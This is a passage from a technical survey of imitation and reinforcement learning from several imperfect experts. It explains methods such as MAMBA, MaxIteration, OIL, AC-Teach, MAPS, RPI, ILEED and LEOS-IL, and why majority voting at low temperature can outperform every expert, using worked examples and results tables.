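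Barreto and colleagues also showed that if every estimate of Qᵏ is within ε of the true value, the policy can fall short of the best expert by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.99, this bound is 200ε. The rule is still used for transfer between tasks, for example in *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) deals with teams of agents, where a policy's value also depends on the teammates' objectives.

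### MAMBA: learning the values while driving

In practice, the learner has to estimate the experts' value functions. Cheng and colleagues' algorithm MAMBA does this in rounds:

1. The learner drives from the start up to a randomly chosen step.
2. A randomly chosen expert takes over and finishes the drive.
3. MAMBA uses the rewards after the handover to update its estimate of that expert's value function.
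4. The learner drives a whole route alone. MAMBA estimates the advantage of each action, using the highest estimated value in each state as M, and makes actions with high advantages more likely.

As in DAgger, the handovers cover situations that the learner gets into but the expert might never reach alone. MAMBA needs the rewards from these drives but not a record of the experts' actions.

A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how far ahead the learner looks. Write δₜ for the one-step advantage at step t, which is the reward at that step plus the change in M. MAMBA scores the action at step t by

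δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

With λ = 0, only the first term counts and the learner imitates max-aggregation. With λ = 1, the values of M in between cancel, as in the proof of the lemma, leaving the reward the learner earned from step t onward minus M at step t. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, with the experts supplying only a standard of comparison. With λ = 0.9, the term ten steps ahead has a weight of about 35 percent.

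Raising λ makes the learner less dependent on accurate value estimates. It also lets the learner do better than max-aggregation, because the score now includes what the learner itself achieves later. In the left-or-right example, the learner could discover that going left is worthwhile if it switches experts afterwards. However, the randomness of later steps also affects the score, so the learner needs more drives to tell which actions are good.

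### What weaker experts added

Cheng and colleagues tested MAMBA on four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, balancing a two-part pole, making a two-legged robot run, and making a four-legged robot run. The experts were neural networks whose training had stopped early.

| Task | Numbers in the state | Best expert's score | Worst expert's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 87 | 9 |
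| Double inverted pendulum | 8 | 4,244 | 2,440 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 1,726 | 1,395 |
| Ant | 111 | 1,051 | 776 |

MAMBA outperformed both reinforcement learning without experts and AggreVaTeD, which improves on a single expert by looking one step ahead, on all four tasks. It did so even with only one expert, so a good part of its lead comes from λ and not from combining experts. On CartPole with one expert, the learner with λ = 0 outperformed the expert but leveled off below the best possible score. Setting λ to 0.9 worked best there, and 0.5 worked worst.

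The researchers then added experts in order from highest-scoring to lowest, and performance still improved. The benefit shrank in tasks with larger states, probably because adding experts leaves fewer drives to measure each one. The number of drives per round is fixed, and half of them are used to measure the experts. On CartPole, that half is four drives, so two experts get about two each per round, while eight experts get one each every other round. The value estimates get worse as the number of experts grows, and larger states already make them harder to learn.

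When Cheng and colleagues used another set of experts, which they call mediocre, adding more beyond a certain number made MAMBA worse on both pole-balancing tasks. In another test, on CartPole, they gave MAMBA the original experts in random order. With a single randomly chosen expert, it learned more slowly than reinforcement learning without any expert. With several, it learned much faster, since at least one of them was probably decent. Using several experts therefore also reduces the risk of relying on a bad one when nobody knows which is good.

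An expert with a low total score can still be the best one in some states, which would explain why weaker experts helped. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the experiments don't show which expert was best in which states. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, noted that each extra expert also supplies more data for normalizing the learner's inputs, which could help by itself.

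Max-following only requires a ranking of the experts' values in each state, which is easier to learn than the exact values. The learner still has to estimate the values for max-aggregation, which adds them to the immediate reward.

### MaxIteration: building the policy one step at a time

Hussing, Kearns and colleagues (2024), in *Oracle-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Max Value Ensembles*, went back to max-following and found a way to learn it that needs weaker assumptions. Their algorithm, MaxIteration, builds the policy in the order in which the learner will use it:

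1. Let each expert drive from the starting states, and fit each expert's value there by regression. The expert with the highest estimate acts at the first step.
2. Drive that first step many times to see which states come next. Let each expert take over from those states, and fit the experts' values again. These estimates decide who acts at the second step.
3. Continue in the same way until the last step.

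The learner thus has estimates of the experts' values in the states that its own earlier choices lead to. For K experts and H steps, the algorithm fits K × H value functions, or 200 for two drivers and a route of 100 steps. The resulting rule only chooses among the experts, so they must be available whenever the learner drives. MAMBA, by contrast, trains a policy that can drive without them.

The main assumption is that regression can learn each expert's value function over the states the learner reaches. Regression doesn't have to be able to learn the value function of max-following, which can be more complicated. For example, if two experts' values are straight lines that cross, the max-following value has a kink where they meet. Hussing and colleagues aim for max-following rather than an optimal policy because they cite a proof that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, this kind of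 regression isn't enough to learn an optimal policy efficiently in general.

How accurate does the regression have to be? Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, and the learner may lose about ε compared with the best expert. Call an estimate bad if it is off by more than ε/2H. If no estimate is bad, each choice costs at most ε/H, which adds up to at most ε over the route. If the mean squared error is α, Markov's inequality limits the chance that a given estimate is bad to 4αH²/ε². With K experts and H steps, a bad estimate turns up in at most a share 4αKH³/ε² of the drives, and each of those drives can lose at most H. Keeping this loss below ε as well requires

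α ≤ ε³/(4KH⁴).

For two drivers, 100 steps and ε = 1, the typical error in a value would have to be below 0.00004, on a scale that goes up to 100. A neural network can't be expected to be that accurate. The guarantee shows that the method is sound in principle, but its performance on real tasks has to be tested separately.

### Where max-following falls short

Hussing and colleagues built small examples to show how much max-following can gain and lose. In the example most favorable to max-following, a driver moves along a row of three positions and earns a point per move. One expert only goes right and the other only goes left, so each gets stuck after at most two moves. Max-following turns around at the ends and earns a point at every step, however long the drive lasts.

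In a less favorable case, only one of three experts earns anything from the starting state, and it earns a single tiny reward. Max-following takes that reward, so it misses the optimal policy, which gives up the tiny reward and earns a point at nearly every later step.

Ties can also make max-following perform poorly. In another example, all three experts have a value of zero at the start. One leads to a state where a different expert does very well, while the other two do not lead to such a state. Because the values are tied, max-following may not choose the useful expert. Max-aggregation would, because it compares actions by how well the best expert does in the next state.

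Small errors in the estimated values have a similar effect. On the bend where A earns 1.0, A's value is 1.2 and B's is 1.1. If the estimates are off by 0.06 each, in opposite directions, B appears better. The learner then copies B both on the bend and in traffic, and earns 1.1 instead of 1.8. That is only 0.1 less than the best driver earns, a kind of loss that the guarantee limits, but the learner has lost the whole gain from combining the drivers. Max-aggregation is much less sensitive to such errors here because it compares 1.8 with 1.1.

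### Robot arms with experts from other tasks

Hussing and colleagues tested MaxIteration on simulated robot arms. They trained one expert on each of 16 tasks and paired the experts at random. Each pair then faced a new task that recombined elements of the old ones. For instance, when one expert could put a box in a trash can and the other could push a plate, the new task was to push the box.

The learner did at least as well as the better expert on every new task. On some, it succeeded where neither expert ever did. On others, it earned more reward but still failed the task. MaxIteration also improved more than fine-tuning the better expert did with the same number of attempts. Hussing and colleagues expect fine-tuning to overtake it with much more data, because max-following has a performance ceiling that fine-tuning lacks. These experiments used a simplified version that updated its choices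 at intervals instead of at every step.

In another test, the three experts were snapshots from a single training run, and the latest was generally better than the others in every state. MaxIteration picked the latest and did not improve on it, as the theory predicts.

### Extensions from 2025

Max-following scores each expert as if that expert had to finish the drive. In *Online Matching via Reinforcement Learning*, Mignacco, Jonckheere and Stoltz (2025) instead score each choice by what the learner itself would go on to earn. In each state, their learner picks an expert at random with learned probabilities, and it raises the probability of experts whose choices beat its current average. The target is the best possible set of these probabilities, which is at least as good as max-following because max-following is one such set. For example, when A earns 0.6 on the bend, the target is A followed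 by B, which earns 1.4. The average shortfall from the target shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds, down to a floor set by errors in the value estimates.

Mignacco and colleagues tried this on a simulated organ exchange with two experts. One always served the longest queue, and the other always made the match with the highest payoff. The learner did better than both. With a larger set of experts, it only matched the best one. If that set included the same two experts, as it seems to have, the learner missed a better combination, which would fit MAMBA's trouble with too many experts.

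*Multi-CALF* (Malaniya, Bolychev and colleagues, 2025) combines two policies, one of which is proven to reach a goal with a certain probability. The combination uses the other policy when that policy's estimated value has improved more, but less and less often over time, so the proof also holds for the combination. On a simulated hopping robot, the two policies scored 1,632 and 1,684, and the combination scored 1,719. That gain of 35 over the better policy is smaller than the combination's standard deviation of 54. The settings also limited the weaker policy to an average of at most about 80 of the 1,000 steps. The result is weak evidence that the two policies had complementary strengths.

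*Collab* (Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) treats language models as experts and can switch between them at every token, which is a word or part of one. Each model proposes ten candidates for the next token. For each candidate, the method estimates how good the finished text would be if the model that proposed it wrote the rest, then subtracts a penalty for deviating from a reference model. It picks the candidate with the highest score. Apart from the penalty, this is generalized policy improvement.

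The combination earned more reward than either of its two models alone. Since the method picks words using that same reward, GPT-4's separate ratings are a better test. In those ratings, the combination tied or beat a single model in 55 to 72 percent of comparisons. Switching between two similar models worked poorly, but adding dissimilar models kept raising the reward.

### What it takes to beat every expert

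The learner has to see the reward, because it can't tell from recorded drives without scores which expert's value is higher. The guarantees also cover only what the reward measures. If the reward counts speed and crashes but not comfort, the combined driver could give a less comfortable ride than any of the experts.

The value estimates also have to be accurate in the situations the learner reaches, and recordings of each expert driving alone are a poor source for that. B's recordings show how B handles traffic after taking the bend B's way, but may reveal little about how B would cope after A's faster exit. Handovers provide that information, but they are expensive with human experts and dangerous on a real road, because a bad driver has to keep driving long enough to reveal how bad the outcome is. MAPS, a successor to MAMBA, chooses more carefully which expert to try.

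Finally, max-following can beat every expert only if different experts are best in different states. A designer can check this after fitting the values by counting how often the top expert changes along the learner's route. MEGA-DAgger's five racing experts, all copies of one program, would probably fail the check. If their steering errors were independent, all five had equal values in every state, and max-following could not have improved on them. MEGA-DAgger still could because it scored individual actions instead of whole experts.

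## How can a learner tell which expert to trust in a given state?

Max-following works only if the learner knows which expert has the highest value in each state. A learner that sees rewards can find this out by trying the experts and measuring the results, but one with only recordings has to infer each expert's skill from how the experts agree and disagree.

### Trying every expert from the same place

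The most direct test is to let every expert drive from the same state and compare the results. Li, Müller and colleagues (2018) did this in *OIL*, short for Observational Imitation Learning. Training repeats three steps:

1. From the current state, the simulator runs the learner and each expert separately for a fixed stretch (300 steps for a car, 200 for a drone) and scores each run.
2. If the best expert outscored the learner, the learner practices that stretch while this expert labels every situation, as in DAgger. Practice stops once the learner scores within 10 percent of the expert, or after 50 attempts.
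3. The learner drives 60 steps further, and the comparison starts again from there.

The car's score is the distance it covers divided by a term that grows as it moves away from the lane center. The drone's score is its total forward speed. Both lose 15,000 points for leaving the course or crashing. Because each score covers a few hundred steps, it can show that an expert entered a bend too fast, which MEGA-DAgger's one-step score can miss.

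The experts were five simple feedback controllers, each tuned in a few minutes. Some were fast on straights but crashed in tight turns, while others were slow and precise. The table gives averages over four test tracks.

| Driver | Drone: gates passed (%) | Drone: time (s) | Car: error from center | Car: time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 100 | 131.9 | 24.1 | 151.4 |
| Expert 2 | 76.4 | 87.0 | 539.6 | 110.0 |
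| Expert 3 | 97.2 | 87.6 | 19.5 | 84.5 |
| Expert 4 | 80.6 | 90.3 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| Expert 5 | 69.4 | 99.7 | 568.4 | 102.2 |
| OIL, all experts | 100 | 81.3 | 17.6 | 74.2 |
| DAgger, all experts | 58.3 | 140.1 | 25.9 | 87.8 |
| Skilled human | 100 | 46.9 | 49.0 | 70.4 |

OIL's car beat all five experts on both measures. Its drone passed every gate, as Expert 1 did, and was faster than any expert. Pooling the experts without selecting among them worked much worse. Behavior cloning had a car error of 13.9 when it copied only the best expert and 388.6 when it copied all five. With only the best expert, OIL's car error was 12.4, lower than with all five, but its lap was slower, at 88.5 seconds, so the extra experts mainly made the car faster.

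OIL has to return to exactly the same state six times to compare five experts and the learner, which is easy in a simulator but impossible on a road. It also uses one expert to label a whole stretch, even if another would handle the second half better. The dataset can still contain conflicting labels, because Li and colleagues combine the labels from all rounds. They also train on squared error, so if different experts performed best in two similar situations, the learner may still average their labels.

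### One critic for all experts

*AC-Teach*, by Kurenkov, Mandlekar and colleagues (2019), trains a single neural network, the critic, to estimate the total future reward after a given action in a given state. This avoids running every expert from every state. At each step, the experts and the learner all propose an action, and the critic rates the proposals. The critic's input doesn't include which of them proposed the action, so adding an expert doesn't require another network.

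AC-Teach also needs an estimate of how uncertain the critic's ratings are. Each time the critic rates an action, the method switches off a random part of the network, so repeated ratings of the same action differ. A wide spread means high uncertainty. To choose a proposal, AC-Teach draws one such version of the critic and takes the action that it rates highest. This technique, known as Thompson sampling, sometimes selects actions whose ratings are uncertain.

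Drawing again at every step would bring back dithering. Kurenkov and colleagues call two experts contradictory if following one of them in some state leaves the other further from the goal, which is what happens when a learner alternates between the two drivers at the stationary car. Their remedy is a commitment rule. The learner switches to a new expert only if

P(new expert's action is better than the current expert's) ≥ 0.6 × 0.99ᵗ,

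where t is the number of steps since the last switch. The method estimates P by fitting a normal distribution to the ratings of each action.

If the two drivers look equally good, P is 0.5. The threshold stays above 0.5 for 18 steps, long enough for the learner to finish the 16-step swerve while imitating one driver. If the other driver's rating is 0.2 higher and both ratings have a standard deviation of 1, P is 0.56, and the learner can switch after eight steps.

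In one test, a robot arm had to move a cube with help from two experts, one that could only pick it up and one that could only place it. AC-Teach learned faster and performed better in the end than the alternatives, which included choosing an expert at random and using a critic without uncertainty. When only a noisy version of the picking expert was available, AC-Teach learned to place the cube by itself, while none of the alternatives learned the task. Adding one, two or four experts that acted at random reduced its performance, but it still outperformed the alternatives. In a simpler task, where a point had to visit four corners in a given order, AC-Teach also learned to ignore an expert that always moved away from the goal.

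The commitment rule's contribution is less clear. Removing it hurt performance on both robot-arm tasks but made no difference on the four-corner task, where Kurenkov and colleagues tested experts built to contradict each other. The critic alone may therefore have been enough to resolve those conflicts.

### Choosing which expert to try next

MAMBA lets a randomly chosen expert finish each trial drive, so it spends as many drives on a hopeless expert as on a promising one. In *Active Policy Improvement from Multiple Black-box Oracles*, Liu, Yoneda and colleagues (2023) replace the random choice. Their algorithm, MAPS, hands over to the expert with the highest

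V̂ᵏ(s) + σᵏ(s),

where V̂ᵏ(s) is the estimated value of expert k and σᵏ(s) is the uncertainty of that estimate. MAPS trains several networks on the same expert's drives and uses their disagreement as σ.

Suppose a well-tested driver has an estimated value of 10 with an uncertainty of 1, and a barely tested driver has 8 with an uncertainty of 5. MAPS adds each driver's uncertainty to the estimate and tries the second driver, because 13 is more than 11. This is the opposite of the remedy for overrated experts, which pulls noisy scores toward the average. Optimism makes sense because MAPS is deciding which driver to measure. If the second driver's true value is 8, a few more drives will shrink the uncertainty until the first driver scores higher. A learner that cannot revise its choice should still pull noisy scores toward the average.

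Liu and colleagues proved a bound on how many times the learner must visit a state to identify the best expert there. For K experts and H steps, the bound grows roughly as K + H² log K, compared with K · H² log K for random choice, so the saving approaches a factor of K. The absolute numbers are still large. In the version for a finite list of states, the uncertainty term for 100 steps and 95 percent confidence is 272/√N after N drives from one state. Reducing it to 10, on a scale where values go up to 100, takes 738 drives.

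On simulated control tasks with three experts each, MAPS outperformed MAMBA, reinforcement learning without experts, and the best expert on three of four tasks. The exception was a walking-robot task, where Liu and colleagues suspect the early value estimates were inaccurate. In a running task with a good, a mediocre and a bad expert, MAPS soon relied mostly on the good one, while MAMBA kept using all three about equally. However, finding an expert who is better overall is easier than finding the right expert for each state, and these experts were snapshots from training runs, which usually improve from one snapshot to the next.

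An extension called MAPS-SE also chooses *when* to hand over. The learner keeps driving while its uncertainty about the most promising expert is below a threshold, and hands over at the first state where the uncertainty reaches that threshold. The threshold needs careful tuning. If it is too high, the learner never consults an expert. If it is too low, the learner hands over almost at once and wastes drives on states where its uncertainty is already low. MAPS-SE improved on MAPS in the running task.

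### When the learner outgrows its experts

Late in training, the learner may drive better than every expert in some states. Imitating the best expert in those states would make it worse. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (Liu, Yoneda and colleagues, 2023) introduced RPI, which solves this by making the learner a candidate alongside the experts.

RPI decides who finishes a trial drive by comparing an optimistic score for each expert, V̂ + σ, with a pessimistic one for the learner, V̂ − σ, where V̂ is the estimated value and σ is its uncertainty. Suppose the best expert has an estimated value of 8 with an uncertainty of 1, and the learner has 10 with an uncertainty of 2. The expert scores 9 and the learner scores 8, so the expert takes over. Once the learner's uncertainty falls to 0.5, its score rises to 9.5 and it finishes the drive alone.

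RPI calculates advantages from M, the highest value among the experts and the learner itself. With this formula, the learner imitates an expert in states where that expert has the highest value, and does ordinary reinforcement learning where its own value is highest. If the highest estimate is too uncertain, RPI uses the learner's own value instead, which protects against overrated experts.

RPI did better than the other methods, including MAMBA and MAPS, on all eight tasks that Liu and colleagues tried. On tasks that reward only success, such as closing a window completely, the pure imitation methods learned quickly and then leveled off, while RPI kept improving. On a pole-balancing task, RPI scored 645 with three experts and less than 600 with any one of them, which suggests that the experts had complementary strengths. Across all the tasks, using the optimistic and pessimistic scores worked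 40 percent better than comparing the plain estimates.

### Inferring skill from recordings

A learner without a reward can still use the record of which expert gave each label. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) introduces ILEED, a method that estimates one good policy and each expert's skill at the same time.

ILEED describes each state by a list of numbers f(s), one for each skill that the state requires. It describes expert i by a matching list ωᵢ of how good the expert is at each skill. The expert's expertise in that state is

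ρᵢ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f(s) · ωᵢ)),

which is always between 0 and 1. For a finite set of n actions, ILEED assumes that the expert acts according to

πᵢ(a | s) = ρᵢ(s) · π\*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / n,

where π\* is the good policy. An expert with ρ = 1 follows π\* exactly, and one with ρ = 0 picks actions at random. For continuous actions, ILEED keeps the centers of the good policy's clusters and makes them wider as expertise falls. Training looks for the π\*, f and ω that make the recorded actions most probable. If every ρ is 1, the method is plain behavior cloning.

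Beliaev and colleagues give an example with three states, three actions and two experts. Each cell below lists the probabilities of the three actions in percent.

| State | Skills needed, f(s) | Good policy | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Behavior cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 80, 10, 10 | 80, 10, 10 | 40, 30, 30 | 60, 20, 20 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 0, 50, 50 | 0, 50, 50 | 0, 50, 50 | 0, 50, 50 |
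| 3 | (0, 1) | 10, 10, 80 | 30, 30, 40 | 10, 10, 80 | 20, 20, 60 |

ILEED estimates ω₁ = (50, −1.79) and ω₂ = (−1.79, 50). In state 3, Expert 1's expertise is therefore 1/(1 + e^1.79), or 0.14. The formula gives the third action a probability of 0.14 × 0.8 + 0.86/3 = 0.40, which matches the table. ILEED recovers the good policy in all three states, while behavior cloning mixes the experts and gets states 1 and 3 wrong. The average log-likelihood of the data is −0.807 for ILEED and −0.865 for behavior cloning.

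A better fit doesn't prove that ILEED has found the right policy. In state 1 alone, a policy that always takes the first action would fit just as well, with expertise levels of 0.7 and 0.1. State 2 rules this out because it needs both skills. If the learner made the same mistake in state 3, Expert 1's expertise in state 2 would be only 0.21, and Expert 1 would take the first action there at least a quarter of the time, but in the data Expert 1 never does. Beliaev and colleagues prove that ILEED can recover the good policy when states overlap in this way, but the proof assumes that the learner already knows which skills each state needs.

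### How much did estimating skill help?

The clearest test consisted of three small grid worlds in a row, where the tasks were to unlock a door, cross a strip of lava, and reach a target in an empty room. Each of three experts always acted well in one world but only part of the time in the other two. The table shows average rewards, where 1 is the maximum.

| How often experts act well outside their specialty | Best expert | Behavior cloning | ILEED, one skill level per expert | ILEED |
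|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

When the experts were nearly useless outside their specialties, ILEED did far better than the best of them without any reward data. It needed both parts of its model, scoring 0.19 with one skill level per expert and 0.10 without data on which expert gave each label. However, the experts' mistakes were random, exactly as the model assumes. ILEED's advantage also disappeared once the experts were fairly good everywhere: at 50 percent, it scored 0.86 and the best expert scored 0.90.

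In the other experiments, letting skill vary by state didn't help, so Beliaev and colleagues gave each expert a single skill level. With one good expert and nine nearly random ones, ILEED scored 0.91 on a grid world with obstacles, while behavior cloning scored 0.18. But ILEED also scored higher, 0.94 to 0.63, when all ten experts were equally good and there was no difference in skill to exploit. One likely reason is that the random part of the model limits how much a single odd label can affect training.

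The results on human data suggest the same thing. Six people of three skill levels used a simulated robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. ILEED's success rate was 6.7 to 8 percentage points above the strongest imitation baseline when the data came from two people of similar skill, and 3.3 to 4 points above it when the data came from two skill levels. With data from all six people, both methods succeeded 78 percent of the time. If recognizing the better operators were the main benefit, ILEED's lead should have grown as the operators differed more in skill. These figures are averages of three runs, so the pattern is only suggestive.

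ILEED correctly ranked five groups of chess players by skill without seeing their ratings, using endgames with only kings and pawns. Its expertise estimates rose from 0.921 for the lowest-rated group to 0.933 for the highest. The learned policy still played poorly, losing an average of 3.27 pawns' worth of advantage per move, though behavior cloning lost 4.00.

### Listening to the experts who are sure

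A learner might also judge an expert by how consistently it acts in a given state. In *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) measure this by the *margin*, the probability of the expert's most likely action minus the probability of the next most likely. Their learner can ask the experts questions during training but never sees a reward. The paper builds on earlier margin-based work, including Dekel et al. (2012).

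With several experts, the learner can take a majority vote among those whose margin exceeds a threshold. Suppose one driver steers left 90 percent of the time at a junction, and two others steer right 55 percent of the time. The margins are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The learner would steer right under a plain majority vote, but with a threshold of 0.3 only the first driver votes, and the learner steers left.

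The learner has to estimate these probabilities from noisy answers. For a single expert, Sekhari and colleagues bound the number of extra wrong predictions over T decisions, compared with always choosing the expert's most likely action. Apart from constants and logarithms, it is at most

ε · T_ε + R/ε

for any ε, where T_ε is the number of decisions with a margin of at most ε, and R measures how much error the learner accumulates while estimating the expert's probabilities. Take R = 20 and ε = 0.2. If every margin is above 0.2, the bound is 100, however many decisions there are. If 1,000 decisions have smaller margins, it rises to 300. Unclear decisions add little because a wrong choice costs little there. If the expert chooses between two actions 55 to 45, picking the less common one lowers the expected agreement by only 10 points.

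The algorithm also makes fewer queries by asking only when its estimated margin is small compared with the possible error in that estimate. In imitation learning, the bound counts only the low-margin states that the expert would visit when acting without noise, so confusing states that the expert would avoid do not increase the bound.

Sekhari and colleagues extend the method to several experts with different strengths, such as a chess player who knows openings and another who knows endgames. Cheng and colleagues' guarantee is useful only if in every state some expert could finish well alone. In Sekhari and colleagues' method, an opening specialist who would lose the endgame can still contribute. Their method outperformed Cheng and colleagues' baselines on a pole-balancing task. But its guarantee is relative to whatever rule combines the experts, so if the confident majority is wrong, the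 learner can meet the guarantee by copying the mistake.

A margin measures how consistent an expert is, not how skilled. A driver who always turns into a closed lane has a margin of 1. A good driver who passes the stationary car on the left and right equally often has a margin of 0, so the rule ignores that driver.

### Working out who probably gave a label

In the more recent *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan and colleagues propose LEOS-IL, which trains a classifier to guess which expert produced each recorded state-action pair. If a pair looks typical of the more skilled experts, it is probably good.

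Suppose two experts supply the same amount of data, and one acts well 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. If a state-action pair is good with probability x, the chance that it came from the first expert is 0.1 + 0.8x. If the classifier estimates that chance at 74 percent, x is 0.8. The experts' skill levels are unknown at first, so LEOS-IL starts with random guesses, uses them to score all the pairs, resets each expert's skill to the share of that expert's pairs that look good, and repeats the process.

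This procedure can separate two kinds of behavior but can't identify which is good. Pan and colleagues therefore ask a reliable expert to check five pairs, though checking just one worked about as well. The learner then practices in a simulator, using the scores in place of a reward, while the method keeps refining them.

The table shows rewards on four simulated robots, learned from six experts whose skill ranged from 10 to 90 percent.

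| Robot | Behavior cloning | ILEED | LEOS-IL | Policy that produced the good data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,342 | 1,428 | 6,085 | 6,766 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,318 | 1,526 | 8,751 | 15,948 |
| Swimmer | 21 | 17 | 305 | 340 |
| Walker2d | 308 | 440 | 3,959 | 5,639 |

LEOS-IL had an advantage over behavior cloning and ILEED because it also practiced in the simulator, while they learned only from recordings. But other methods that practiced in the simulator with the same mixed data earned at most half of LEOS-IL's reward. ILEED did about as badly as behavior cloning here, perhaps partly because the bad actions came from a half-trained policy that makes consistent mistakes, whereas ILEED models mistakes as random.

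LEOS-IL also worked when the experts acted well only 5 to 15 percent of the time, earning a reward of 5,932 on Ant. However, the user has to set the share of the data to treat as good, and Pan and colleagues set it to the true share. In the same test, raising this setting from 10 to 20 percent cut the reward to 1,756, while lowering it to 5 percent made almost no difference.

LEOS-IL needs experts who differ in overall skill. If a driver who specializes in bends and one who specializes in traffic each act well half the time, both have a skill level of 0.5, and the formula gives every state-action pair a 50 percent chance of coming from either driver, whatever its quality. LEOS-IL works well for cleaning up data of mixed quality, but it doesn't solve the problem in ILEED's three-world test.

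### Confident mistakes and shared mistakes

| Method | Sees rewards? | Experts available during training? | What else it needs | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OIL | Yes | Yes | A way to return to the same state | The best expert changes within a stretch |
| AC-Teach | Yes | Yes | Many trials | The critic's ratings are still poor |
| MAPS and RPI | Yes | Yes, to finish drives | Good estimates of uncertainty | The learner reaches unfamiliar states |
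| ILEED | No | No | Expert identities, and states with overlapping skills | Experts make consistent mistakes |
| Confidence-based vote | No | Yes, to answer questions | Margins that reflect accuracy | Experts are sure and wrong |
| LEOS-IL | No | Only for a few checks | Expert identities, a simulator, and the share of good data | Experts have equal overall skill |

With a reward, a learner can detect that a confident expert is wrong, although it may have to crash first. Without a reward, it can mistake the expert's error for skill. Suppose a lane is closed and a driver can go left, straight or right, but only right is safe. One driver always steers right and another always steers left. ILEED can treat one driver as fully skilled and the other as random, which gives their two actions a joint probability of 1 × 1/3 = 1/3. Treating both as skilled followers of a policy that goes each way half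 the time gives only 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. ILEED therefore treats only one driver as skilled, but the actions in this state don't show which one, so the choice depends on its estimates of the drivers' skill in related states.

If a second driver also steers left, the wrong action looks more likely to be correct. The three drivers' actions have a probability of 1/3 if left is correct and 1/9 if right is correct. Unless other states provide strong evidence against the two drivers, ILEED copies them and rates the only safe driver as random. A confidence-based vote also picks left, because all three margins are 1.

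The learner needs information about that particular state, such as a reward or a check by someone reliable. Better analysis of these labels wouldn't help, since the recordings would be identical if left were the safe side. The few checks in LEOS-IL don't solve this either, because they can only reverse all the scores at once.

If *every* expert steers left, OIL can't learn to steer right even with a reward, because all its labels come from experts. In AC-Teach and RPI, the learner can also try its own actions, so it can still discover that steering right is safe.

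## Can plain copying outperform every expert without any reward signal?

ILEED beat every expert without a reward signal, but it needed a record of which expert gave each label. Even without that record, ordinary behavior cloning on pooled recordings can produce a learner that outperforms everyone it copied. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) call this effect transcendence and demonstrate it with chess programs that learned only from weak players' games and reached a higher rating than any of those players.

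### Why an exact copy can't beat the best expert

Let R(π) be the average reward of policy π over a fixed collection of test situations. A learner transcends its experts if

R(learner) > maxᵢ R(πᵢ).

The reward only grades the learner afterwards. The learner never sees it.

Zhang and colleagues start with an ideal case. The learner has unlimited data and can represent any policy, and each of the k experts is equally likely to label any situation. Training by cross-entropy then produces the even mixture of the experts, π̄. In each situation, the mixture's expected reward is the average of the experts' expected rewards, so

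R(π̄) = [R(π₁) + … + R(πₖ)] / k ≤ maxᵢ R(πᵢ).

If three chess players find the best move 50, 60 and 70 percent of the time, a learner that copies them exactly finds it 60 percent of the time. More data or a larger network won't help, because the learner already copies them perfectly.

The proof covers single decisions in fixed situations. In a longer task, the learner's own actions determine what it faces next, so the mixture can beat every expert. In Hussing and colleagues' row of three positions, the left-only and right-only experts soon get stuck. A learner that tosses a coin between them at every step never stays stuck for long, and earns about 67 of a possible 100 points in 100 steps. But at the stationary car, mixing two safe drivers in the same way produced a learner that crashed 92 percent of the time. The bound is therefore a reasonable guide for a whole game of chess, but the proof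 does not cover that case.

### How a low temperature turns copying into voting

A learner doesn't have to act on its learned probabilities as they are. A *temperature* τ can sharpen them first:

p_τ(a) = p(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b p(b)^(1/τ).

At τ = 1 nothing changes. Suppose three moves have probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 percent. At τ = 0.75 these become 42, 35 and 23 percent, and at τ = 0.1 they become 79, 21 and less than 1. At τ = 0.001 the learner practically always plays the first move. This is *low-temperature sampling*. (Zhang and colleagues write the formula slightly differently, but it has the same limit as τ approaches zero.)

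In an even mixture of experts, the most probable action is the one with the most support among them, so sampling at a low temperature amounts to taking a vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that some low temperature gives transcendence, meaning the model outperforms every expert, exactly when always taking the top action would beat the best expert.

Whether plain copying can outperform every expert depends on the kind of errors the experts make. Suppose a position has two possible moves, and a single player picks the right one 60 percent of the time, independently on each occasion. With enough recordings of that position, the learner sees a 60–40 split and always plays the more common move, which is the right one. It therefore outperforms the player even though it has no other expert to copy. But if the player makes the same choice every time a position comes up, more recordings only repeat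 the same errors, and the learner needs other experts to cancel them out.

Take five experts with fixed opinions, each right in 60 percent of positions, with independent errors. The majority is right when at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.683.

If each of five experts is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right 31.7 percent of the time. Adding experts widens the gap between the majority's accuracy and each expert's. With 101 experts, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time if each expert is right 60 percent of the time, and about 2 percent of the time if each is right 40 percent of the time.

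With more than two options, a vote can succeed even when most experts are wrong, because the wrong votes may be split among different options. Suppose each of five experts is right 40 percent of the time, but no two ever make the same mistake. At least two experts are right 66.3 percent of the time, and their shared choice wins. If only one expert is right, five different options get one vote each, and a random pick among them is right a fifth of the time. Overall, the vote is right 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 31.7 percent when there is only one wrong option.

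Different errors can cancel in the same way. Suppose two players each find the right move 40 percent of the time, but otherwise one plays blunder A and the other plays blunder B. A low-temperature copy of either player would always blunder. In an equal mixture of the two, the right move has a probability of 40 percent and each blunder has 30, so a low-temperature learner always plays the right move.

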